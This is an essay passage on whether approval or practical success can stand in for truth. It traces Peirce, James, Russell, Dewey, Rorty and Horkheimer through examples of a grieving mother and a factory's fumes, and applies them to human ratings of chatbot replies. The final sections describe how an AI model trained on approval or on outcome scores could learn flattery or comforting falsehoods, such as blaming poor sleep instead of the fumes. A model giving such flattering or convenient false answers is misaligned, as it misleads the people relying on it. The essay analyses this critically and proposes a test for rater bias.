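The defence therefore applies better to careful designs than to much of the preference data that developers already have. The InstructGPT instructions told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without explaining whose standard to use, and Coyne finds similar gaps in many, if not most, of the instructions in the literature. One rater may have reported what the company would want, another a belief and a third a personal liking, but the reward model receives all three as the same kind of click. Coyne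 recommends separate procedures for separate qualities, so that experts judge factual accuracy and a representative group judges politically controversial questions.

### Taste, tone and contested value

Critics of approval assume that an evaluator can be wrong. That isn't obvious when the evaluator is judging which of two limericks is funnier, or choosing between a brisk tone and a chatty one. David Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste", which appears in *Readings in the History of Æsthetics*, describes a philosophy in which "all sentiment is right", because a feeling, unlike a belief, refers to nothing beyond itself. If so, a rater who enjoys the limerick has made no error, and the jury calculation doesn't apply, because there is no correct answer for raters to get right 60% of the time.

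Hume reported that view without endorsing it. In the text published by Hume Texts Online, he says it is natural to seek a standard of taste, a rule that could reconcile people's different sentiments. He found it in the joint verdict of what he called true judges, who have a delicate sense for the work, practice, experience in comparing, good sense and freedom from prejudice. His standard is still a form of approval, but only by people who have put themselves in a position to appreciate the work. A poet reading praise of his own poem doesn't qualify. Critics have long objected that one may already need the standard to recognise a true judge.

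The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether there are facts that make a verdict on a contested moral question correct. Where there are none, a developer who refuses to go by anyone's approval has to use something else, most likely the developer's own opinion. The defence of approval is strongest in these cases, but they are fewer than they may seem, since Coyne places tone and style under extension. A company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks, and customers' preferences are useful evidence for that decision but don't bind the company.

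People seem to treat these questions differently from factual ones. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries before having them talk with language models. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter, with averages of 86 to 89. They gave an average of 54 to the importance of a model reflecting their values, and their answers varied widely.

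Flattery can work against a person's interests even when there is no fact about which reply is best. Someone who describes a quarrel with their sister may love hearing that walking out was brave, but care more about reconciling with her. A beginner who posts a poem may enjoy being praised for it, even if the praise doesn't help with their main goal of writing better poems.

The survey offers indirect evidence that what people approve of in the moment can differ from their settled preferences. After talking with the models, participants explained why they chose their favourite reply, and those explanations correlated only weakly with what they had earlier called important. Kirk and colleagues didn't test flattery, and they suggest that the conversations, the models or the task design may explain the gap. It is also possible that the ratings were the better guide and that people describe their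 preferences badly in the abstract.

A defender can reply that the beginner who later regrets the praise is also giving a verdict, so the case supports relying on considered approval rather than a quick click. That reply doesn't work for someone so changed by years of flattery that they never regret it. A critic can call that person worse off only by appealing to an interest the person would deny having even after long reflection, and a defender who recognises no such interests must accept that nothing went wrong.

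## Practical success as a test of truth: the pragmatists and Russell's objections

Practical success is a different test from approval, because a belief can serve its holder's purposes whether or not anyone approves of it. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, American philosophers known as pragmatists argued that "true" has to be explained by the difference true beliefs make to experience and action. Their critics, most famously Bertrand Russell, replied that this would make some comforting falsehoods true.

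Suppose a ship from a fishing village sinks in a storm with everyone aboard, and no wreckage comes ashore. One sailor's mother believes that her son is alive in a foreign port. He is dead, but the belief lets her sleep and keeps her going to work.

### Peirce's four ways to settle a belief

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, describes doubt as an uneasy state that people struggle to escape, and belief as a calm one that they want to keep. He calls this struggle inquiry and holds that its only aim is to settle opinion. He argues that a firm belief satisfies people completely, whether it is true or false, though they may protest that they want a true one. This view seems to allow the mother to hold on to whatever belief calms her.

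One way to do so is tenacity, which means choosing a belief, repeating it to oneself and avoiding anything that might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it turned him against free trade. The mother could refuse to open letters from the shipowner. Peirce admits that this can go well. If death is annihilation, a man who is certain of going to heaven enjoys his belief and will never be disappointed. But Peirce thinks tenacity usually fails because people live among others who disagree. The mother's neighbours believe that the crew drowned, and sooner or later it will occur to her that their opinion may be as good as hers.

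An institution can remove that difficulty by making everyone believe the same thing. It teaches the approved doctrine, keeps people ignorant of reasons against it and frightens dissenters into silence. If the parish taught that lost sailors always live on abroad, the mother would hear no other opinion. Peirce calls this the method of authority, and considers it far more successful than tenacity and perhaps the best method for most of mankind. But no institution can regulate opinion on every subject, and some people will notice that people in other countries and other centuries believed otherwise. They begin to doubt the doctrine when they realise that they hold it only because of where they grew up.

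Under the a priori method, nobody forces a belief on anyone. People talk, consider the matter in different lights and gradually adopt what they find "agreeable to reason", by which Peirce means what they are inclined to believe rather than what agrees with experience. Plato, for example, found it agreeable to reason that the distances between the celestial spheres should match the lengths of strings that sound in harmony. After many sincere conversations, the villagers might find it agreeable to reason that the sea would not take so good a young man without some sign.

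The a priori method is the closest of Peirce's four methods to judging by approval. Discussion is free and the participants may be thoughtful, but their inclinations decide the outcome. Peirce says the method is known for its comfortable conclusions, because people naturally believe certain flattering things about themselves until they run into facts that contradict them.

He considers the a priori method more respectable than tenacity or authority, but its failure more obvious. It makes inquiry resemble the development of taste, which follows fashion. As a result, metaphysicians have swung between material and spiritual philosophies without ever agreeing. Free discussion removes some accidental influences but magnifies others. A Christian who consults only his own conscience may conclude that polygamy is immoral, and then learn that Hindus consider the Christian treatment of women immoral.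 He then has to suspect that his conclusion came from his upbringing more than his reasoning.

The remaining method, science, settles beliefs by appeal to something independent of human opinion. It assumes that there are real things whose properties don't depend on what anyone thinks of them, and that anyone with enough experience who reasoned enough about them would reach the same conclusion. In the village, this would mean writing to foreign ports, questioning the crews of ships that passed through the storm and looking for survivors. Peirce argues that science is the only one of the methods that people can follow well or badly. The mother can't practise tenacity wrongly, since whatever she thinks will protect her belief counts as correct, but an inquirer who misreads a port register has made a mistake that checking it again can expose.

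Peirce's main argument against the other methods is a psychological prediction that they won't keep beliefs settled, but an isolated village might keep a false belief settled permanently. Near the end of the essay he adds that people want their opinions to coincide with the facts, and that there is no reason why tenacity, authority or inclination should bring this about. This objection is better, but it relies on the wish for truth that he earlier dismissed as a fancy. It will persuade only people who start to doubt a belief when they see that something other than the facts produced it. The mother may realise that she believes her son is alive because she can't bear the alternative, and still believe it.

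In "How to Make Our Ideas Clear" (1878), Peirce drew a definition of truth from the scientific method. The true opinion is the one on which everyone who investigates is fated to agree in the end. It depends on what investigation would produce if people carried it far enough, not on how many people hold the opinion now. Peirce allowed that human perversity might make everyone accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the species lasts, but he held that this would not make it the outcome of sufficient inquiry, so a belief that everyone shares can still be false.

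Peirce's definition of truth has trouble with facts that leave no traces. The son died either on deck or in the water, but perhaps no amount of inquiry would reveal which. Peirce thought it unphilosophical to assume that investigation could never answer a meaningful question. That is a reason to keep investigating, but it doesn't show that investigation would ever find the answer.

### James and the long run

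William James, a psychologist and philosopher at Harvard, made pragmatism famous and gave practical consequences a larger role in it. *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth as Developed by Peirce, James, and Dewey* (1914), a doctoral thesis, recounts how Peirce came to object to what his would-be disciples did with the doctrine.

In *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*, James (1907) starts from the dictionary definition of truth as agreement with reality, but finds it hard to say what agreement is. It can't always mean copying, because although people can picture a clock's face, few can picture its works, and nobody can picture past time. James asks instead what difference an idea's being true makes to anyone's life. He answers that a true idea leads people to the thing itself or its surroundings, or helps them deal with it better than they otherwise would. For example, a man lost and starving in the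 woods finds what looks like a cow-path and thinks of a house at the end of it. If he follows the path and reaches a house, he has verified the thought.

People seldom verify their beliefs themselves. They accept that Japan exists without visiting it, and James compares such beliefs to banknotes, which circulate as long as nobody refuses them. But he holds that somebody must have checked something directly, or the system would collapse like a currency with no cash behind it.

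James calls the true "only the expedient in the way of our thinking". He means expedient in the long run and on the whole, because a belief that suits all the experience so far may not suit what comes later. Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the earth at the centre, was expedient for centuries until, in James's phrase, experience boiled over. James also applies later judgements to the past, so what astronomers now say about the planets was already true in Ptolemy's day, even though no one then had arrived at it.

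James asks that a belief not only give comfort but also fit what people perceive, the principles of logic and arithmetic, and the truths they already hold. He says that these demands leave very little freedom in choosing a hypothesis.

The mother's belief does badly by this standard, even though it helps her sleep. She writes to foreign ports, and nobody there has seen her son. She saves money her other children need for his return. She has to invent a new explanation for each year of silence, and the explanations conflict with more and more of what she knows about him.

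James had given his critics an opening, however, in *Pragmatism* (1907), the book that contains the lecture. He suggested there that belief in the Absolute, the all-embracing mind of idealist philosophy, is true to the extent that it gives people "moral holidays" from worrying about the world. In *The Meaning of Truth* (1909), he regretted his unguarded language and withdrew the suggestion. He kept the weaker principle that if two views of the universe are equal in every other respect and only one satisfies a vital human need, sane people will favour that one. This principle would not support the mother once the ports had replied. Before any evidence came in, it might let her choose the more comforting view, but always breaking ties that way is a bias towards comforting views.

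### Russell's and Moore's objections

Russell reviewed *Pragmatism* in January 1908 and reprinted the review in *Philosophical Essays* (Russell, 1910). He summarizes James's view as the claim that a truth is anything which it pays to believe. On this view, we would have to find out whether a belief pays in order to find out whether it is true, and Russell thinks this is usually harder. He considers it easier, for example, to discover whether popes have always been infallible than whether the effects of thinking them infallible are good on the whole.

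Someone trying to find out whether the mother's son is alive could start by asking at the ports, but to find out whether her belief is useful they would have to trace its effects on her sleep, her savings and her other children, compare them with what would have happened if she had given it up, and decide which outcome was better. That inquiry also depends on further facts, such as whether she sleeps better. Russell points out that a pragmatist must be able to know these facts without first asking whether it is useful to believe them, so the definition can't cover everything people know.

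The English philosopher G. E. Moore, in a paper of the same year, granted that truth has some connection with usefulness and that many true ideas are useful, but he argued that some true ideas are useless and some useful ones are false. The mother might correctly count the floorboards in her son's room and gain nothing by it. If she had died a month after the shipwreck, her false belief that he was alive would have been useful to her for the rest of her life.

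Russell gave less weight to such cases than Moore did, and thought there were few, if any, in which it is clearly useful to believe something false. He objected that under the pragmatic definition, the belief that a thing exists could be "true" even if the thing did not exist. He considered someone troubled by solipsism, the idea that he is the only person in the universe. Believing that other people exist would work well and make him happier even if there were none, but learning that the belief works would not cure his loneliness, because he wants other people to exist. Likewise, the mother wants her son to be alive, and hearing that it is useful to think so would not console her, because her comfort comes from believing that he is alive.

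Russell then separates a criterion of truth from the meaning of truth. A property A is a criterion of a property B if the same things have both, and the criterion is useful if A is easier to detect than B. A library catalogue is a useful criterion of which books a library holds, because checking it is quicker than searching the shelves. But even if the catalogue contains no errors, "the book is in the library" means that the book is somewhere on the shelves, not that the catalogue lists it. According to Russell, the pragmatists argue that usefulness is a criterion of truth and then think they have shown that it is what "true" means.

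He supports this with an argument about what happens in a person's mind. Suppose someone persuades the mother that it would be useful to believe her son is alive, and she concludes that it is true that he is alive. She has plainly moved from one thought to another, but if "true" meant "useful to believe", the two thoughts would be the same.

Russell would have objected much less to pragmatists who claimed only that usefulness is a criterion of truth. But they would still need evidence that usefulness and truth go together. To collect it, they would have to compare useful beliefs with true ones in many cases, so they would need some other way of telling which beliefs are true.

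He also distinguishes two meanings of "works". A scientist says a hypothesis works when observation confirms its consequences and contradicts none of them. A pragmatist, as Russell reads James, says it works when believing it has good effects, including emotions and actions. The mother's belief that her son is alive fails in the scientist's sense, because someone in some port should have seen him and nobody has. But it helps her sleep, so in that respect it works in the pragmatist's sense. The achievements of science are evidence only for the first kind of working.

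In a 1909 essay on pragmatism, Russell also raised a political worry. F. C. S. Schiller, James's ally at Oxford, had remarked that a doctrine that works gains social recognition, which in turn helps it work. If neighbours must play along and avoid mentioning drowning to keep the mother's friendship, the false belief works for the whole village. Russell argued that, if success were the only standard, persecution could make a doctrine true and warships would settle questions in metaphysics. The philosopher Max Horkheimer later made the related charge that a test of success favours existing conditions.

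### James's replies

James replied that he had meant good consequences to be the underlying motive for calling anything true, a motive the believer may be unaware of, and not the sign by which people ordinarily recognise a truth. A mother who believes her son is alive doesn't calculate that the belief helps her and then infer that it is true. As a description of how people ordinarily form beliefs, this avoids Russell's complaint that usefulness is hard to measure. But it also means that usefulness can rarely serve as a test. Anyone who hopes to settle a doubtful question by asking which answer is more useful to believe must still add up all the effects.

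James replied to Russell's argument about meaning by comparing truth to eloquence. Calling a speech eloquent describes its power over an audience, but the speech isn't about eloquence. Likewise, calling a belief true describes how it works, but the belief is about its object. James can therefore agree that "he is alive" and "it is useful to believe that he is alive" are different propositions, and that a person can believe either without the other.

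Nobody can sensibly assert "he is alive" and deny "it is true that he is alive", or the reverse. If "it is useful to believe that he is alive" can be right when he is dead, then people don't mean "useful" when they say "true", and the reply doesn't answer Russell's objection on this point.

James gave two answers to the charge that he counted beliefs in nonexistent things as true, and they don't fit together well. One is that "true" always means true for somebody. A critic who thinks Francis Bacon wrote Shakespeare's plays can agree that James's belief in Shakespeare works for James and is true for him, while denying that Shakespeare wrote them. By this reasoning, the mother's belief is true for her. Russell argued against such talk in his 1909 essay with the example of a grocer who calls margarine butter. The grocer means the same by "butter" as the customer who says it isn't butter, and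 the grocer is wrong. "True for her" seems to mean only that she thinks it true.

James's other answer is that a thing must exist for someone to say truly that it does. An object that fits the belief must be there to find, and nothing else the person is aware of may contradict the belief. This makes the mother's belief false, even though it comforts her. It meets Russell's objection, but only because the belief's truth now depends on whether her son is alive rather than on her comfort. James came close to accepting this when he wrote that in innumerable cases an idea works only because its object exists.

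The American philosopher J. B. Pratt, one of James's critics, held that an idea is true if its object is as the idea represents it. James asked him what this "as" consists in. He invented the word "skrkl" and imagined someone claiming that the idea behind it was true. He argued that nobody can tell what would make that idea true unless something connects it with one object rather than another and something could count as its success or failure.

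This demand is fair, and Russell's library example doesn't meet it, because the example assumes that each entry refers to a particular book. But the demand concerns how a belief comes to be about something. Once the mother's belief is about her son, it is true if he is alive and false if he isn't.

Moore's examples of useless truths are a weak objection to James's view. James required only that people could verify an idea, not that anyone had. He compared an unverified truth to an heir who has not yet received the estate. Someone could count the floorboards, and James thought it sensible to store up such extra truths in case one became important.

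James has more trouble with useful falsehoods. Experience would probably correct the mother over a long life, but not if she dies after a month. He could appeal to what she or others would have found if they had kept looking. Whether the belief was true would then depend on possible verification and not at all on its actual success.

Other critics accused pragmatists of reducing truth to a majority vote. James answered that people form their opinions under pressure from experience, that some have had more experience or interpret it better, and that the truer opinions tend to survive systematic comparison. He claimed only that a future consensus would probably contain more truth than any one person's opinion now. This expectation is reasonable if people keep seeking information from outside their group, but much less so if they only compare opinions with one another.

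Readers still disagree about what James meant. Dewey (1916), in *Essays in Experimental Logic*, blamed misunderstandings of James on his attempt to combine several different uses of the pragmatic method. Donaldson, in *What was James’s Theory of Truth?*, reports that many readers have found little in the theory but a tangle of mistakes, and defends James as a pluralist about truth.

### Dewey's warranted assertibility

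John Dewey, the third of the early pragmatists, tried to keep the believer's comfort out of the account. In *Logic: The Theory of Inquiry* (1938), he preferred the term "warranted assertibility" to "belief" and "knowledge". He describes inquiry as beginning in an unsettled situation. People propose a solution, work out what would follow from it, and act to find out whether it does. If this resolves the situation, they are warranted in asserting the result and can rely on it in later inquiries, which may lead them to revise it.

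For Dewey, the problem in the village is that a ship is missing and nobody knows what happened to the crew. The mother's distress results from that problem. Her belief relieves her distress, as a sleeping draught would, without settling what happened to the crew.

Russell gave a chapter of *An Inquiry into Meaning and Truth* (1940) to Dewey's idea of warranted assertibility. He took it to mean that a belief is warranted if it is a useful tool for satisfying someone's desires. Dewey replied in "Propositions, Warranted Assertibility, and Truth" (1941) that Russell had turned a doubtful situation into a private doubt, and the private doubt into a discomfort that any pleasant belief could remove. Dewey meant that a solution must satisfy the conditions of the problem. An inquirer may enjoy having solved the problem well, but that enjoyment depends on the solution being sound and can't help to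 make it sound. He compared a solution that meets the conditions of a problem to a key that fits a lock.

This refutes the charge that Dewey made truth depend on what people want, but it leaves a gap between warrant and truth. Suppose a careful captain mistakenly swears that he met the son in Lisbon a year after the storm, and the port register lists a man of the same name. The mother has inquired properly, so she is warranted in asserting that her son is alive, but he is dead. Dewey could accept this, since he expected later inquiries to overturn some warranted assertions. But he endorsed Peirce's definition of truth itself, so he also took on Peirce's difficulty with facts that leave no traces.

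Russell (1959) wrote in *My Philosophical Development* that his essential disagreement with the pragmatists was that they would judge a belief true if it has certain effects, while he would judge an empirical belief true if it has certain causes. The mother's original belief came from longing, not from anything that happened to her son. That is a good reason to distrust it, similar to Peirce's reason for distrusting beliefs that are merely agreeable. But a belief that comes from longing can be true by luck, as hers would have been if a passing ship had rescued him. A belief's causes, like its effects, are better as a criterion of truth than as an account of what truth means.

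### Rorty on agreement among peers

Richard Rorty, an American philosopher who revived pragmatism in the late twentieth century, gave warranted assertibility a more social meaning. In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), he described it as what our peers will, other things being equal, let us get away with saying, and he rejected the demand that truth be something more. Peirce had wanted something independent of human opinion to settle beliefs, but Rorty thought that people only have to answer each other's questions and objections. On his view, the mother has no further objections to answer once everyone in the village accepts her story.

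Rorty accepted that a unanimous village could be wrong. He recognised a cautionary use of "true", in which "justified, but perhaps not true" warns that a better-informed audience may one day reject what everyone now accepts. But in "Is Truth a Goal of Enquiry?" (1995), he argued that truth is not a separate goal from justification. Someone who wants true beliefs can only look for evidence and answer objections, which is also what someone who wants justified beliefs does, and by pragmatist standards a distinction isn't worth keeping if it makes no difference to practice.

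Huw Price, an Australian philosopher who shares much of Rorty's pragmatism, replied in "Truth as Convenient Friction" (2003) that it does make a difference. He imagines a community whose members criticise one another for being insincere or for asserting things without good grounds, but never simply for being wrong. Suppose the mother has the Lisbon captain's sworn statement, while her daughter, who hasn't heard of it, has a letter from a sailor who watched the ship go down. Both women are sincere and have good grounds, so in Price's community neither would have any complaint against the other. They could leave the matter there, as people do when one likes a dish and the other doesn't. Ordinary speakers assume that at least one of the women is mistaken, which gives them a reason to compare the two documents. Price calls this pressure friction, and he argues that people would have little reason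 to debate their differences without it.

Rorty could answer that people who only wanted to agree would also compare the documents, but they could instead agree by burning the daughter's letter. Rorty can condemn the burning if the community's standards of justification forbid it. If the villagers changed those standards because the letter upset everyone, he could say only that some later audience might object. The daughter can object more simply that her brother is dead and the letter is evidence of it.

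## Horkheimer's charge of conformism and how far it reaches approval scores

Villagers who burned the daughter's letter would be protecting a belief that comforts them. The German philosopher Max Horkheimer thought that whole societies protect false beliefs too, often because someone's wealth or power depends on them. If he was right, judging ideas by their success favours the ideas that suit the people already in charge. He made this argument against the pragmatists in *On the Problem of Truth* (1935). The Gestapo had seized his research institute's building in Frankfurt two years earlier (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Max Horkheimer*), and by 1935 he was running the institute in exile at Columbia University in New York.

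Suppose solvent fumes are giving a factory's workers headaches, and a safety officer has to report the cause. Her managers would find a reason to reject a report that blamed the fumes, because the firm would then have to pay for ventilation. They would promote her for blaming poor sleep, since the firm could respond by handing out a leaflet.

### Why a majority can't settle the truth

Horkheimer thought that people can be simply right or wrong, even though knowledge is never complete. He wanted to avoid two positions he saw around him: that someone could possess a final truth, through religion or a philosophical system, and that every claim is true only for some person, group or period.

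His example is a person with tuberculosis. A doctor who uses today's concept of tuberculosis and denies that the patient has the disease is wrong, even though medicine may one day change or abandon that concept. The diagnosis also holds for people who ignore it or call it unimportant. A future doctor with a better theory could explain what today's doctors had found, which would improve on their diagnosis without showing that the patient had been healthy.

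Horkheimer reasons in the same way about a man who believes he is the rescuer of his people. Whether he is depends on whether what he says and does actually rescues them, not on his own conviction or the opinion of the majority. German readers in 1935 would have thought of Hitler.

Likewise, a vote among the factory's staff wouldn't change what is in the air. The workers may suspect the fumes partly because they want better conditions, but Horkheimer doesn't hold this against them, since a theory can express the interests of one class and still be true for the people who deny it.

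### Success under existing conditions

Horkheimer agreed with the pragmatists that people should test ideas in practice. He quoted Epicurus, who said that people want a doctor's knowledge for the sake of health, not for its technical perfection. Practical tests also protect people against anyone who claims a truth available only through revelation or to a chosen few.

But he distinguishes two things people may mean when they say that experience has confirmed an idea. They may mean that sound instruments and careful reasoning have shown it to be true, as an air sample would for the fumes. Or they may mean that the idea is useful to its holder or to others, as blaming poor sleep is useful to the officer. Russell had separated much the same two meanings of "works". Horkheimer adds an account of when an idea works in one sense but not the other.

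Horkheimer argues that it is easy to believe science and human welfare advance together while a society is promoting people's creative powers. Once its institutions start to hold people back, more truths threaten someone's interests, and people who state them come into conflict with the existing order. In such a society, the belief that whatever proves useful must be true is a "harmonistic illusion". He traces it to "limitless trust in the existing world", because people who hold it assume that every good idea will eventually get a fair trial, much as defenders of free competition assume that every good product will find buyers.

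A calculation shows how unfair trials distort the result. Suppose fumes are causing headaches in 100 factories, and each factory's safety officer reports on the cause. Half blame the fumes and half blame poor sleep. Managers accept 10% of the reports that blame fumes and 90% of those that blame sleep. That makes 5 true reports and 45 false ones, so 90% of the accepted reports are false. If next year's officers copy the accepted reports in proportion, only 10 out of 100 will blame fumes, and managers will accept 1 of those reports along with 81 false ones.

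James would reply that the headaches will continue, and that experience will eventually show that the explanation is false. Horkheimer answers that confirmation is itself a historical event, which people can obstruct or interrupt. A firm that forbids air sampling might keep the false explanation working as long as the factory stays open. Horkheimer asks whether the power of slanderers confirms the claims that helped them gain it, and whether a defeat for the forces of freedom disproves their theory. He concludes that anyone who equates truth with success "makes himself an apologist for the reality dominant at any given time".

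This is a good reason not to treat failure as disproof, but anyone whose theory has failed can also use it as an excuse. The inventor of a useless medicine can say that hospitals won't try it because they profit from disease. Horkheimer defends Marxism in a similar way. He considers Marx's predictions of concentrated capital and growing unemployment confirmed, and he attributes the movement's defeats mainly to mistakes that leave the theory intact. But he admits that a complete defeat would refute the trust in the future that is part of the theory.

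Telling a suppressed truth from a failed idea requires separate evidence of the suppression, such as a memo forbidding air samples at a factory. It also requires evidence for the idea from somewhere the suppression doesn't reach, such as a similar factory under different owners.

Horkheimer objected less to practical tests in natural science, where an experiment separates the claim, the object and the test. It is harder to establish whether an idea works for a society, because what helps a privileged group may harm everyone else. He thought such conflicts were deepening, and that usefulness had therefore become "a dubious principle".

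### Reason as a tool

*Eclipse of Reason* (Horkheimer, 1947) turns from the truth of ideas to the goals they serve. Horkheimer uses "subjective reason" to mean the ability to find suitable means for purposes people already have. Objective reason, which he finds in Plato, Aristotle and German idealism, would also judge the purposes by asking how they fit into a rational order that includes human beings and their aims.

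Horkheimer argues that subjective reason has gradually displaced objective reason, so calling justice better than injustice has come to sound as meaningless as calling red more beautiful than blue. If a powerful group finds dictatorship useful, the only reasoned objection left is that it might endanger the group's own interests. He had already described this kind of reason in *End of Reason* as the "optimum adaptation of means to ends", and observed that modern war needs it as much as business does.

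Suppose the factory's managers ask an engineer to reduce the number of headache complaints, and the engineer finds that a longer complaint form will do it at almost no cost. The goal is at fault, though the calculations may be correct. Subjective reason can criticise a goal only by showing that it gets in the way of another one.

Horkheimer treats pragmatism as the philosophy of this kind of reason. In a passage reproduced by Quotewise, he says it candidly reflects the spirit of business culture, the very practicality that philosophical reflection was meant to counter. He also accuses pragmatists of denying the difference between laboratory and philosophical thinking. An experimenter can take the purpose of an experiment as given, but a philosopher should ask whether humanity's present course is the right one. In an extract in Goodreads' *Eclipse of Reason Quotes*, he writes sarcastically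 of a society that makes usefulness its gospel while it leaves machines idle, shelves important inventions and spends countless working hours on advertising and weapons.

In Horkheimer's account, people can conform without believing what they go along with. "Well-informed cynicism is only another mode of conformity," he writes. An example would be a safety officer who knows about the fumes but shrugs and blames poor sleep.

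### Was he fair to the pragmatists?

In 1943, Dewey, his follower Sidney Hook and the philosopher Ernest Nagel defended scientific method in the magazine *Partisan Review* against a revival of religion and metaphysics, which Hook called a new failure of nerve. Schmidt (2007), in *The Eclipse of Reason and the End of the Frankfurt School*, reports that one chapter of Horkheimer's book began as a response to their articles. Horkheimer did not want a return to religion, and the chapter criticises the revival of medieval philosophy as well as Hook's kind of naturalism. But a follower of Dewey could still see objective reason as part of the same failure of nerve. If two people claim to perceive different rational orders and neither will test the claim in experience, only authority or force can decide between them.

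The pages on pragmatism came late. C. Wright Mills, a young sociologist who read the manuscript for the publisher, asked for more on the subject. Schmidt finds that Horkheimer knew rather little about pragmatism when he gave the 1944 lectures behind the book. After one lecture, a listener suggested that Dewey might offer a way out of the difficulty Horkheimer had described. Horkheimer likened Dewey to the French philosopher Henri Bergson and repeated his old criticisms of Bergson. After some reading for the book, he wrote to a colleague that he now felt like an expert.

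The German sociologist Hans Joas argues that Horkheimer misunderstood the pragmatists and took his picture of them largely from the German philosopher Max Scheler. J. C. Berendzen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Max Horkheimer*, agrees that Horkheimer was not their best interpreter, but thinks Horkheimer's quotations and footnotes suggest that he worked a fair amount with the original texts.

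Dewey's reply to Russell also answers the main charge. The problem in the factory is the workers' headaches, so satisfied managers and a promotion do not solve it if the workers are still ill.

Dewey also did not share the trust in free competition that Horkheimer found in pragmatism. Wright (2020), in a thesis on the two schools, describes how the Pullman railway strike of 1894 sharpened Dewey's criticism of unrestrained capitalism. Dewey also borrowed Russell's distinction between scientific technique, meaning particular applications of scientific method, and scientific temper, a cautious attitude that treats general rules as working hypotheses. He thought people would misuse the technique without the temper, which is close to Horkheimer's complaint about instrumental reason. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey argued that people can investigate goals as well as means, by finding out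 what pursuing them would require and lead to. Investigating the longer complaint form would show that it leaves the workers ill.

Horkheimer could still ask who gets to decide that the headaches are the problem. The managers may have started the inquiry because complaints were expensive. Tutt (2018) similarly objects in *The Missed Encounter Between Critical Theory And American Pragmatism* that reshaping people's habits to suit an environment of exploitation and forced competition may only adapt them to domination.

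Dewey hoped people could overcome such conflicts through intelligence rather than violence. Wright traces this hope partly to the reformer Jane Addams, who saw the Pullman strike as the tragic result of a misunderstanding and believed that all people share the same interests. If she was right, managers and workers who investigate the headaches together should be able to agree on ventilation. If the managers gain from leaving the workers ill, they have a reason to prevent the investigation, and Horkheimer's account fits better. The disagreement is more about how societies work than about what truth is, and some later writers have found the two schools compatible. Leist (2008), for example, aligns his own version of critical theory with American pragmatism.

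Horkheimer also needs a standard of his own. Shea (2021), in *Postmetaphysical Conundrums*, discusses a dilemma posed by the critic Georg Lohmann. If Horkheimer condemns instrumental reason on the basis of a metaphysical truth, he contradicts his own account of the end of metaphysics. Without such a basis, his condemnation is little more than a personal protest. Shea thinks Horkheimer does have a basis, in a way of thinking that never assumes a perfect match between concepts and the things they describe, but argues that he turns this into a timeless doctrine and so falls back into the metaphysics he had rejected in the 1930s.

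Horkheimer's earlier standard was simpler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as calling the striving for happiness "a natural fact requiring no justification", so for him social theory starts from suffering and the wish to overcome it. This standard is enough to condemn the longer complaint form. It is less helpful when relieving one person's suffering adds to another's, and it doesn't clearly rule out flattery, which may relieve suffering briefly.

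The lack of a secure standard weakens Horkheimer's criticism of goals more than his criticism of success as a test of truth, because we don't need a theory of the highest good to see that a promotion is poor evidence about what causes headaches.

### Three tests for an AI's answer

Horkheimer was writing about theories and societies, so applying his argument to AI outputs is an inference beyond what he claimed. Suppose the safety officer asks a chatbot what is causing the headaches and wants a paragraph for her report. The reply may win her approval, it may succeed in practice, which here means getting her report accepted, and it may be true.

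| Reply | She likes it | Managers accept the report | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor sleep is causing the headaches | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fumes are causing the headaches | No | No | Yes |
| Fumes are causing them, and ventilation would pay for itself in fewer sick days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The owners are poisoning the staff on purpose | Yes, if she resents the owners | No | No |

The third reply passes every test, so a reply can be both true and successful even in this factory. Practical success also depends on what the officer wants. If she wants the headaches to stop, the reply about poor sleep fails.

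A rater's approval of a reply is weak evidence that it will succeed, because she judges it before anyone has used it. The jury of children preferred the cook for the same reason. The pragmatists agree with approval's critics on this point. James's lost man verifies his thought by following the path to a house, not by liking how the path looks.

Practical success is imperfect evidence of truth. Someone who takes antibiotics for a cold will usually recover within a week or two anyway, and may wrongly credit the drug. As Moore pointed out, a false belief can also be useful. If Horkheimer is right, the falsehoods that succeed most often will be those that suit the institution deciding what succeeds.

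This matters if developers try to avoid flattery by scoring outcomes instead of reactions. A model trained on whether managers accepted the report could learn to attribute the headaches to poor sleep, even if nobody pressed a thumbs-up button. Training on whether the headaches became less frequent would do more to reward identifying the fumes, provided someone measured headaches and not just complaints.

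Horkheimer's point about majorities is an objection to inferring truth directly from approval. The fumes are still there however many managers prefer the reply about sleep. But approval from a well-placed evaluator, such as an occupational physician with air samples, may be good evidence.

*Eclipse of Reason* raises the problem that a true answer can still serve a goal that isn't worth pursuing. A chatbot that helps design the longer complaint form may please the managers, achieve their goal and say nothing false. Verifiable rewards don't remove this problem, since a unit test can show that a program works but not whether anyone should run it.

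The comparison with pragmatism is limited because James was trying to explain what truth is, while a developer that collects ratings is measuring preferences. Developers rarely claim that an answer is true because raters prefer it, though a model trained on ratings of factual answers can still learn the raters' mistakes. The tuberculosis example applies to only one of Coyne's three jobs for raters, giving evidence about a fact.

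Horkheimer's suspicion of given goals might apply to the other two, because he thought economic forces shape what people take to be their interests. But taken far enough, that suspicion would disqualify every panel, and a developer would still have to get its goals from somebody.

Horkheimer's explanation also applies only when someone has a stake in the answer. A crowd-worker comparing two replies about the boiling point of water loses nothing by picking the right one, so a mistake probably comes from haste or ignorance. The charge is stronger when the evaluator's employer, or the company that deploys the model, would lose money if people believed the true answer. Raters may then mark down the true answer even if they recognise it.

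Researchers could test for this bias with factual questions whose answers are known. The true answer would cost a particular firm money on half of the questions and nothing on the other half, and the two halves would be equally difficult. Employees of the firm and outsiders with similar training would then choose between true and false replies. If the employees reject the true reply more often than the outsiders do, and only on the questions where it would cost the firm money, their interests are probably distorting their judgments. If both groups do equally badly on both halves, Horkheimer's explanation isn't needed.

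## Do evaluators prefer agreement to truth?

An employee who rejects a true report about solvent fumes may be protecting the firm that pays her. Most people who compare chatbot replies have no such interest to protect. Critics of judging AI by approval think these people will still tend to prefer replies that agree with them, while defenders think people who are well placed to judge will tend to prefer true replies.

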